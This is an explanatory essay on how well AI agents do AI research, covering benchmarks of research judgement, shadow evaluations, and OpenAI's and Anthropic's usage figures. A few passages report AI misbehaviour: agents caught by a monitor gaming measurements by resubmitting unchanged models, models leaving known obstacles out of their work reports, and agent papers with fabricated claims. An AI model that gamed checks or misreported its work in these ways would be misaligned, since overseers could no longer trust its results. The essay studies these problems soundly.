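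The researchers then had people carry out the ideas, which few studies of this kind do. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each received a randomly assigned idea, from either a person or the model, and spent over 100 hours on it. Other experts then reviewed the resulting short papers. Scores fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas. This closed the original gap, and on many measures the human ideas now scored higher.

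This is a small study of an old model, but it exposed a serious problem with rating proposals. An idea can look novel because nobody has thought of it, or because everyone who thought of it saw that it wouldn't work. Reviewers who only read the proposal can't easily tell which is true.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested current models, and human reviewers who read the proposals gave the agents' ideas an average overall rating of 39, compared with 50 for human ideas. They also scored the agents' ideas lower for soundness (41 against 50), contribution (45 against 53) and likely success (54 against 69). Reviewers weren't told which proposals came from agents, but they labelled the agents' proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews and the human ones in 41%, so some of the gap may be prejudice against AI writing. The scores don't show a decline since 2024, because the two studies used different reviewers,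 topics and questions.

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) tested an agent that also formulated its own research questions. People supplied instructions and one or two sentences about the research area, and the agent took five projects from a question to a finished paper without further help on the research. AI reviewers found the papers good enough, or nearly good enough, for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. The kind of research the agent produced depended heavily on those one or two sentences and on the procedure for forming a question, so some of the weakness may lie in the harness, which is much easier to change than the model.

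### 936 studies in twelve weeks

The largest experiment so far ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss papers. Thirty-five laboratories, some with links to Stanford and MIT, chose models, general topics and budgets. Their agents read the literature, proposed hypotheses, ran computational experiments and wrote 936 studies, each with its code and data. They also exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms and withdrew some of their claims. One laboratory started a journal with agents as authors, editors and reviewers.

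Two AI judges compared 202 of these studies with recent preprints by people, without knowing who had written what. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of ten:

| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
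| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' lead on rigour is large, but there are good reasons to discount it. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) reports that when important criticisms led to a check against the code and data, the main conclusion was overturned in 77 of 156 cases. AI judges also give high scores too easily, because an agent that has learned what a careful paper looks like will score well with a judge that has learned the same thing. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites a test in which experts read ten agent-written papers that an automated reviewer had accepted, and 59% of the experts' reviews flagged fabricated or unsupported claims.

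Human papers lead on novelty by only 0.4 points, but this may be the more trustworthy result. If the judges do favour AI-written papers, the true gap is larger than that. The lead also fits the organisers' observation that agents often picked familiar topics and made small changes to existing tests. Human researchers often do this too, and the comparison was with ordinary recent preprints, which typically aren't very original, so the agents fell slightly short of a fairly modest standard.

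The laboratories themselves reported how much their staff had intervened, and no outside scientists have reviewed the organisers' report. People also had to sort through the results to decide which deserved attention.

### When everyone has the same ideas

A preference for familiar topics is a bigger problem in a thousand agents than in one. Tang and Yang's *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* found that agents' ideas stay closer to their starting papers than later human work does, which raises the possibility that widespread use of agents would narrow science as a whole. A field can still progress when most of its researchers are cautious, as long as a few pursue unusual ideas, because those ideas occasionally turn out to be right. Neural networks, for example, were unfashionable for long periods.

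Copies of one model differ only in what the harness gives them, while human researchers also differ in their training and personal relationships. The copies may therefore all converge on the same idea. Si and colleagues' 4,000 candidates, generated by one model, are a small example of this. In the alphaXiv experiment, the agents also tended to cite other work from their own group, which could further narrow the range of ideas they pursue.

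Developers could try to make agents' ideas more varied by giving copies different reading lists, mixing models from several companies, or rewarding an agent for ideas far from those of the others. Such a reward needs careful design, because agents could easily earn it with silly ideas. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods gives a community of agents the range of a human field, though there is no known reason why they couldn't.

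### Why a proof is easier to find than a research idea

Language models' results in mathematics look far more impressive than their results in AI research, although similar models produced both. The most likely explanation is that mathematical results are easier to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents do best where success is easy to verify, while in open-ended research it often takes a long time to tell whether anything has succeeded.

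Lean checks a proof one step at a time. If a step fails, the agent learns immediately where the problem is and can try another. If a lemma (a minor theorem on the way to the main one) passes, it stays true whatever the agent later builds on it. This is how an argument of 17 million lines can be sound. Lean is just as effective at finding errors in proofs written by people. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, news appeared of a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument relied on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

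Results in AI research are a less reliable basis for further work. A change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, or may conflict with another change that also helped by itself. When an experiment fails, the idea may be wrong, the code may have a bug, or somebody may have picked a bad setting, and researchers have no equivalent of the kernel for finding out which.

Tests also cost money. Suppose that one in a thousand of an agent's ideas for improving training works. If the agent had a free checker that was never wrong, it could try them all. But suppose each test is a $1,000 training run that passes every good idea and 5% of the bad ones. Testing a thousand ideas then costs $1 million and leaves about 51 apparent successes, of which only one is real. Testing those 51 again costs $51,000 and leaves three or four. A third round costs under $4,000 and usually leaves just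 the good idea.

Nearly all the money goes on the first round, so in this example bad ideas cost far more than false alarms. If each test cost $1 million instead, the same search would cost over $1 billion.

Some AI research is already close to mathematics in this respect. Autoresearch's five-minute runs are short enough that an agent can make progress even if most of its guesses are bad, and Patel expects a lot of AI research to work in much the same way. If he is right, the ability used to find the Riemann proof should transfer fairly well. But when experiments are expensive, an agent can't make up for poor ideas by trying more of them. If one in a hundred of its ideas worked instead of one in a thousand, it would need about 90% fewer experiments.

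## Can these systems judge which research is worth doing?

An agent whose ideas are mostly bad can still save money if it recognises the good ones before testing them. Suppose again that one in a thousand of its ideas works and that each test is a $1,000 training run. If it could rank a thousand ideas well enough that the good one was always in the top hundred, testing those hundred would cost $100,000, instead of $1 million for all thousand. If its ranking were no better than chance, testing only the top hundred would miss the good idea nine times in ten.

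Research judgement includes ranking ideas before trying them, a skill that coding practice doesn't necessarily teach. A researcher who picks a poor direction may still get working code and tidy graphs for weeks, and she rarely finds out what another direction would have produced. Kanke cites a May 2026 METR report that found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

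### Shadow evaluations

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by a Princeton-led team, describes the most detailed test of this ability, a method called shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, and the people who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer. The paper is unpublished, so the agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

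The team took two research questions, one from each of two unpublished submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first was how a language model's personas are structured and how well people can control them. The second was how to build a detector that warns when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a prediction model was built for. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness, had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional credit for graphics processors and full web access.

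The original authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and the detector paper 1, a "strong reject". David Africa, who graded the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Before the results were known, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, and their median estimate was 30%.

They were wrong about the engineering, though. Nine of the eleven who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the agents ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, and one of them repaired four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Both graders also thought the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own first ideas, so the agents went wrong only after a sensible start.

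The team identified five ways the agents went wrong. The first was misjudging how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The detector agent tried a few statistics based on the prediction model's internal workings, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

The agents also responded to criticism without much imagination. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision and found many of the flaws the human graders found, such as hand-picked personality traits. But it listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave them similar weight, so they added caveats where they should have redesigned the experiments.

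A third problem was that neither agent started again when its approach had failed. The detector agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours. It had over a hundred hours left but never tried a seventh, and wrote a paper arguing that a detector of this kind couldn't work.

The agents also used their time and money badly. The personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although they could check the balance at any time. One declared its work complete seven hours early, just after its reviewer had rejected the draft again.

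Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them without review. One agent never used the paid review it had been told to get.

The last two problems are probably the easiest to fix. A harness can count pages and prevent an agent from finishing while there is money left and the reviewer is unhappy. It is much harder to write a rule to determine whether six failed approaches mean that the problem is impossible or that the agent has given up too soon.

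### How far to trust two rejections

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written both. They had also answered the questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own methods. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, which they disclose as a possible bias. But the papers had faults that a blind reviewer would probably notice, and the team has released the reviews, along with the logs for the paper that is now public.

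The setup may have hurt the agents in two ways. They had to produce a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed the detector agent towards its negative result. A bug in OpenClaw also forced the team to reset the detector agent's session 14 times and the personas agent's five times, and each reset lost some context. Still, the agent with fewer resets made much the same mistakes.

The team then gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent found a real data set, which was an improvement, but it made no original contribution. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending nearly all the $3,000 in just over two days. Most of that went on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly or writing it up.

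Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes plans to repeat its evaluations regularly, with more papers and newer models. For now, most of the evidence on newer models comes from narrower tests of judgement.

### Choosing at a fork

Scoring a decision requires knowing how the alternative would have turned out. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) get this information from records of agents that attempted the same task several times. Sometimes two attempts proceed the same way up to a point and then fork. In our arithmetic study, two attempts would fork at the crashed run if one restarted only that run with the new setting and the other restarted all ten.

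Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the two directions at a fork. Each attempt continues to the end and produces some evidence, *E*₁ or *E*₂, such as test results. A measure *U* turns this evidence into a score, and the better direction is

*y* = arg max *U*(*Eᵢ*), where *i* is 1 or 2.

The model being tested sees the task, the shared history and the two directions, but nothing that happened afterwards. Its taste is the share of forks at which it picks the better direction:

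taste = (forks at which the model picks *y*) / (all forks).

Pan and colleagues collected 502 forks, 390 from software engineering and 112 from AI research. Only 172 come from pairs of attempts. The rest come from single runs in which an agent tried something, saw it fail and switched to something that worked. The single runs are weaker evidence, since more effort might have made the abandoned approach work. However, two human reviewers read what had happened in a sample of 100 questions and agreed with the recorded answer in 98.8% of the cases where they had a clear preference.

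Many models tend to favour whichever option comes first, so each model answered every question twice, with the options swapped the second time, and got credit only if both answers were right. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. The best of 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%.

The models did much better on easy forks than on hard ones. They scored 62.3% on average when the history already contained a fact that settled the matter, but only 21.0%, no better than guessing, when the answer became clear only after much more work. Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score changed by −0.2 points from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting.

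This looks bad for the models, but perhaps nobody could have chosen well at the hardest forks. The two reviewers chose a direction before seeing the outcomes, but the 98.8% comes from their judgements afterwards, so it doesn't show how often a person would have been right beforehand. Some luck also affects *y*, because it depends on how two particular attempts went. A test like this will therefore count a good decision as a mistake if it happens to turn out badly.

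### Training better judgement

Pan and colleagues also tried to train research taste into Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. They gave one copy, the teacher, the direction that had turned out better, and it wrote out reasoning that led to that choice. They then trained the student copy to produce the same reasoning without being given the answer. On engineering tasks not in its training data, the student's score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%.

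Some of this gain may not reflect better judgement. With the options in a single order, the untrained model was right only 42.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring also counts unreadable answers as wrong, so training may partly have taught the model to answer in the right format.

The student's choices were still useful in practice. A separate agent solved 14.6% of 41 new programming tasks by itself, 33.7% with the student's advice, and 39.0% with perfect advice. But the researchers had found the forks by studying earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the agent also learned from the advice which decisions would matter, information that somebody starting a new research project doesn't have.

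The training covered only software. It shows that a model can learn to make better decisions from recorded outcomes, but not that what it learns from fixing code would help it plan research.

### Ranking and forecasting research

In Kanke's rTaste, six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small experiments in sets of five. They estimated how likely each experiment was to pass a threshold they had set and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI auditors judged the results.

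The auditors and two AI novelty judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of judgement, because the agents' rankings beat the simple rule of choosing whichever experiment the agent wrote down first by only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

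An agent that tends to think of its best idea first has some judgement. But the experiments agents wrote down first were also the most obvious, and AI judges generally favoured obvious experiments. For one of the papers, all eight agents and teams built on the four larger models began with the same check of a mathematical argument.

The agents' forecasts were moderately good. Kanke used the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The agents scored 0.192, which is better than the 0.240 for simply predicting the usual success rate, since lower scores are better. However, a fresh copy of the same model did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments, after reading only the paper and the experiment descriptions. The agents' extra reading apparently did little to improve their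 forecasts. Kanke didn't ask human researchers to make the same predictions, so we can't tell whether people would have done better.

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests judgement on a larger scale, that of a whole field. It has 500 questions, which a model must answer from papers published before a cutoff date, most often in late 2025. For example, a model might have to say which of several research directions will gain momentum, or which problem is holding back a particular area. *ForeSci* then compares the answers with what researchers published later.

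Agents designed for research made it easier to see which evidence supported their decisions, but they forecast only modestly better than plain language models. They often cited relevant papers and then made the wrong prediction. Adding a check between the evidence and the final decision reduced this problem, so the harness may cause some of it.

rTaste's experiments are tiny, with at most 45 minutes on one graphics processor, but each has a result of its own. ForeSci covers decisions that matter more, but it uses what the field did next as a substitute for what was worth doing. If a brilliant direction was unpopular in 2025 and still is, a model that recommended it gets no credit. A high score could therefore come from being good at predicting fashion, which is no help to anyone looking for the next Copernicus.

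*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses expert opinion instead. It tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Across 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team estimates that another experienced researcher would be right 77% of the time. Researchers still disagree fairly often, even though the team had them discuss their differences and kept only the judgements they held strongly.

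A less demanding use of judgement is to reject proposals that can't work. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 proposals reconstructed from submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference, and labelled with the soundness scores that the conference's reviewers gave. It found that language models were biased towards approving proposals. An agent with this bias would save little work by screening proposals, because it would still have to test nearly all of them.

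### When every attempt gets a score

Models do much better when somebody else has chosen the problem and a program can score every attempt. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight AI research tasks of this kind, such as choosing training data. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, but the same coding agent implements the experiments for every model, so differences in coding ability should matter less. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty-four human experts took part under the same conditions, and models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

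They measure how much computation good choices save:

compute multiplier = (hours the expert needs to reach a score) / (hours the model needs to reach it).

A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, doubling took 14 months.

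This is the best evidence against the view that models can't acquire research judgement. But it concerns only the choice of experiments, since the problems were already fixed. The quality of the models' final results has also grown much more slowly than their multiplier, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Recent progress has therefore mostly been in reaching good solutions sooner.

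In the transcripts, Claude Fable 5.1 drew conclusions from too little evidence, a weakness that also appeared in the shadow evaluations. The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop isn't statistically significant. The experts in the comparison could also see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would do against experts working under the same conditions.

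No invented method was found in the 540 model submissions classified, or in the human experts' submissions. The experts mostly combined known methods, as the better models did. These tasks evidently reward choosing sensibly among known techniques, which is a large part of AI research but not all of it.

More reasoning seemed to help in TasteVal, unlike in *The Tasteful Agent*. Opus 5's multiplier rose with each increase in reasoning, probably because the model could use the extra time to search the literature, study finished experiments and decide in advance when to stop a new one. A model at a frozen fork can only reason further about the information it already has.

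### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Quick tests with measurable results can also make up for poor judgement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, spent about half an hour training the model with each one, and shared the results.

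Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the agents had achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. The evaluator also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

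The agents made progress on all ten behaviours, and their top method for each also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. But they didn't eliminate the behaviours. In two of the sycophancy runs, for example, they achieved 23% and 29% of the possible improvement.

Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the same behaviours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, the agents could find a good method without good judgement about any single attempt.

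More surprisingly, 30 new runs that started from the researchers' ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. An expert's choice of direction evidently helps little when an agent can find out within an hour whether a direction works.

People still chose which behaviours to correct and how to measure them, and those choices gave the experiment its value. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise. A monitor also detected agents cheating on the measurements in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

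### Missing ability or missing practice?

Across three of these experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the two rejected papers, found methods that beat the researchers' ideas, and scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the scores of the best human experts. The same model can therefore look like a strong or a weak researcher, depending largely on whether someone has supplied a good way to measure success.

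People who think judgement is a distinct gap can argue that better scores on measurable tasks won't close it. In the shadow evaluations, the reviewer kept telling the agents that their work wasn't good enough, but they couldn't respond sensibly to that feedback. In *The Tasteful Agent*, models did no better than chance at the forks that required the most foresight, however long they reasoned. rTaste tested much newer models, but their rankings of their own ideas still added little information beyond the order in which they had thought of them.

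The other explanation is that models have had very little practice. Developers can easily reward a model for passing a test, but rewarding one for dropping a bad project early is much harder. Decisions improved where outcomes were available for training, as in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that companies may not yet be training models directly for experimental judgement. If so, the rapid rise in TasteVal scores was a by-product of other improvements.

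For decisions within a project, the second explanation fits the evidence better. A multiplier that doubles every three months is hard to reconcile with a fixed inability. Human researchers also seem to develop judgement through experience, and they still disagree a good deal. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of them.

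A thousand shadow evaluations would cost up to $3 million in model use, which a large AI company could easily afford. But each one also requires an unpublished research question and days of reading by an expert who knows that question well. An AI reviewer could replace the expert if it were accurate. The agents' own reviewer correctly rejected both of their papers, but both were bad, so it might reject everything. Another AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, so a model trained to win its approval would learn to produce papers that aren't good enough.

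Choosing the research question is harder still, because the outcome may take years to appear. Researchers took two years to discover that OpenAI's 2020 advice about network size was wrong. A company could train a model on past cases like this one, but the records don't show how rejected projects would have turned out, because nobody ran them.

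## How much do these agents speed up AI research?

Agents that are bad at choosing research questions can still save time for the researchers who choose the questions. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how their staff use agents. These figures show fairly clearly how much the agents are used, but it is much harder to tell from them how much sooner a better model arrives as a result.

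*Research acceleration* (November 2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI paper published on 6 September that year, sorts its evidence into three groups: inputs, such as the use of coding agents; the research process; and outputs, meaning improvements in the models. The inputs have grown far more than the outputs.

### How long the agents run

In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday that people worked. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. By the November report, the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5, according to ixbt.com.

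The August figure measures only the agents' running time, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains, although Fortune (2026) described it as more than three days of "research output" for every day that people worked. The figure adds up the hours of all the agents working at once, including those that other agents started, so 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for every eight hours of human work. Three agents that each spent a workday failing to fix the same bug would count as three workdays. A harness that splits tasks among more copies can also raise the figure without producing more research.

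Spending has grown even faster. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent time a day in mid-August, $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. Researchers evidently find agents worth using, but they don't pay the bill themselves, so they might keep spending more even if each extra dollar added little to their research.

### How often they succeed

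Success rates are a better measure of agents' research ability than running time is. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own doubled to 46%, and their success rate on longer tasks rose even faster.

Success rates still range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for the code that serves finished models. Agents successfully launched a training run only 35% of the time. For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October.

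For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents fail more often at those tasks, which seems likely for open-ended research, the true success rate is lower than the published one.

Failures may also be hard to spot. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A grader that relied on the agent's own account would miss some of those obstacles.

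OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, and such a change could bias the trend in either direction. The percentages understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder tasks as the models improved, and overstate it if researchers learned which tasks to keep for themselves. Grouping tasks by length helps only a little, because two four-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

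### What people still do

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the six months before the report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A correction might take only a minute, but someone has to notice that the agent needs it.

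Some of the time that agents save is easy to see. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours to work on improving its systems. TechRadar reports that building and testing an experimental tool can now take one day instead of several.

OpenAI also classified its agents' output by stage of research and found that high-level planning was still a tiny fraction. This is limited evidence that the agents do little planning, because plans take few words. An agent could write "stop this project" and change the next three months of work, while a routine program can run to thousands of lines.

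There is better evidence that people still do most of the planning. OpenAI's staff credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. One specialist in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, told OpenAI that they knew better than the agents which ideas deserved attention, but weren't at all sure this would last.

Academic scientists also mostly bring their own questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring a new direction often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, but those developing a specific question usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. All three researchers work with OpenAI, and the scientists had enrolled in a special ChatGPT plan, so they may be keener on AI than their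 colleagues.

### Anthropic's index

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic uses a six-level scale, designed by the research organisation Epoch AI, to measure how much of Anthropic's research and development involves Claude. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

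Claude led 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, but Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached level 5.

This is a large change in six months, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff have a quarter less to do. At level 4, someone still has to write the prompt and supervise. Agents can also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose a team makes ten charts a week by hand, and Claude starts making another thirty. Claude now leads 75% of the work, measured in charts, but the team spends as long as before on its own ten. The value of the extra charts depends on whether anyone learns from them.

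Both companies are measuring products they sell. They decide what to count and which results to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-made work. A constant bias in the grader would distort the level of the figures more than their trend. But the trend would also be misleading if newer models were better at producing work that merely looks good to a grader. The independent evidence is much less favorable than either company's figures. In shadow evaluations, outside experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

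### Faster tasks and faster research

Suppose a research project takes a certain amount of time from start to finish. Let *f* be the share of that time that goes on work agents can take over, and let *s* be how many times faster that work becomes. The rest of the project, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before, while the automated part shrinks to *f*/*s*. The whole project therefore gets faster by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

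Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be split across many processors.

If agents take over 80% of the project and do that part ten times as fast, *f* = 0.8 and *s* = 10. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its former time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Even if the agents were infinitely fast, the project would still take 0.2 of its former time, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

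| Share of the project automated | Automated part twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

Once agents are fast, the share of research work they can do matters far more than their speed. If they do 80% of the work ten times as fast, research overall speeds up by a factor of 3.6. Making them infinitely fast would raise that factor to 5, while raising their share to 99% at the original speed would raise it to 9.2.

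The same arithmetic explains why researchers who use very fast agents can still feel busy. In the first example, people's part of the project takes as long as before, but its share of the total time grows from 20% to 71%. OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks to take up a larger share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

The formula assumes that the project stays the same. But a researcher with help from agents may repeat an experiment ten times instead of twice, and get a more reliable result in the same number of weeks. The formula doesn't count this progress, but it also doesn't count the time people lose when agents mislead them.

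### Why a success rate is not *f*

OpenAI's 46% can't be used as *f* in the formula, because it is a share of the *tasks that people delegated*, while *f* is a share of *all the time a project takes*. The maximum speed-up of about 1.9 that it would give is therefore meaningless. For example, a researcher who spends most of the week in meetings and delegates two small tasks, both successfully, has a success rate of 100% but an *f* close to zero.

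A success rate also leaves out the cost of delegating. Imagine a task that would take a researcher three hours. She needs half an hour to explain it to an agent and check the result, and if the agent fails, she does the whole task herself. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, her expected time is

0.5 + 3(1 − *p*) hours.

At *p* = 46%, this comes to 2.1 hours, so she works about 1.4 times as fast as before. At 79% it is 1.1 hours, and she works 2.7 times as fast. At 25% it is 2.75 hours, so using the agent is hardly worthwhile.

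Delegating saves time only if explaining the task and checking the result take less than 3*p* hours, where *p* is the agent's success rate. This limit is 83 minutes at a success rate of 46% and 45 minutes at 25%. Checking research code that produces a plausible but wrong number can easily take longer, so agents may slow a researcher down even when they succeed fairly often.

The example understates the agent's usefulness because a failed attempt may still leave some useful code, and the researcher can do something else while the agent works. It also overstates the agent's usefulness by assuming that she catches every failure. If she misses one, she may build on it for weeks.

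### When computing power runs out

Researchers spend part of an AI project waiting for training runs to finish, and an agent that writes code faster doesn't shorten those runs. If the runs take 40% of a project and agents do everything else, ten times as fast as people would, the whole project speeds up by a factor of only 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2.

Computing power also limits how many experiments a laboratory can run. Suppose it has enough chips for a hundred runs a week. If agents increase the number of experiments worth trying from two hundred to two thousand, the laboratory still runs a hundred. It gains only if the agents' ideas are better, or if somebody chooses better among them.

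OpenAI's records suggest that in August its researchers already had more experiments to run than computing power to run them. On 7 August, the company restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly increased their work on other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. An agent that only added more ideas would therefore mostly have lengthened the queue of experiments.

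OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. It doesn't attribute this entirely to agents, because its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. Running coding agents also leaves less computing time for training, unless the agents save at least as much as they use.

An agent might well get more research out of the same computing power. It can stop a doomed training run early or make the training code more efficient, as Karpathy's autoresearch did. In TasteVal, the best model chose experiments well enough to match the best human results with less than half the computing time. If that result carried over to large projects, it would be like giving the laboratory twice as many chips. So agents could get past the limit on computing power, but this depends on their judgement, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence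 for their coding.

### What researchers would trade

OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation what they would give up to keep advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

These answers allow a rough estimate of the speed-up. Suppose a team without agents would produce at least 60% as much if it lost 40% of its people. If a researcher values the remaining people plus agents as much as the full team without agents, then the agents multiply output by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The same reasoning about computing power gives at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

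I don't put much weight on the exact numbers, because they are opinions from people who may never have compared the two situations. A team that lost the only person who understood its data might lose far more than that person's share of its output, so the true speed-up could be higher. But researchers who thought agents had made them five times as productive should have been willing to give up much more than 40% of their colleagues.

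### What the models themselves suggest

If agents made research several times as fast, we might expect models to improve several times as fast too. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capabilities index, and it estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the index. That is only 17% faster, and the comparison favors OpenAI, because OpenAI says its models score higher on its own version than on the original.

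An April 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* looked for acceleration on four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it on three. The report attributes the acceleration to a new kind of model, the reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The acceleration began before agents were doing much of the AI research.

At OpenAI, agents' running time per researcher has risen elevenfold, while the models have kept improving at close to their earlier pace. A sceptic can therefore argue that the extra agents can't be speeding up research as a whole very much.

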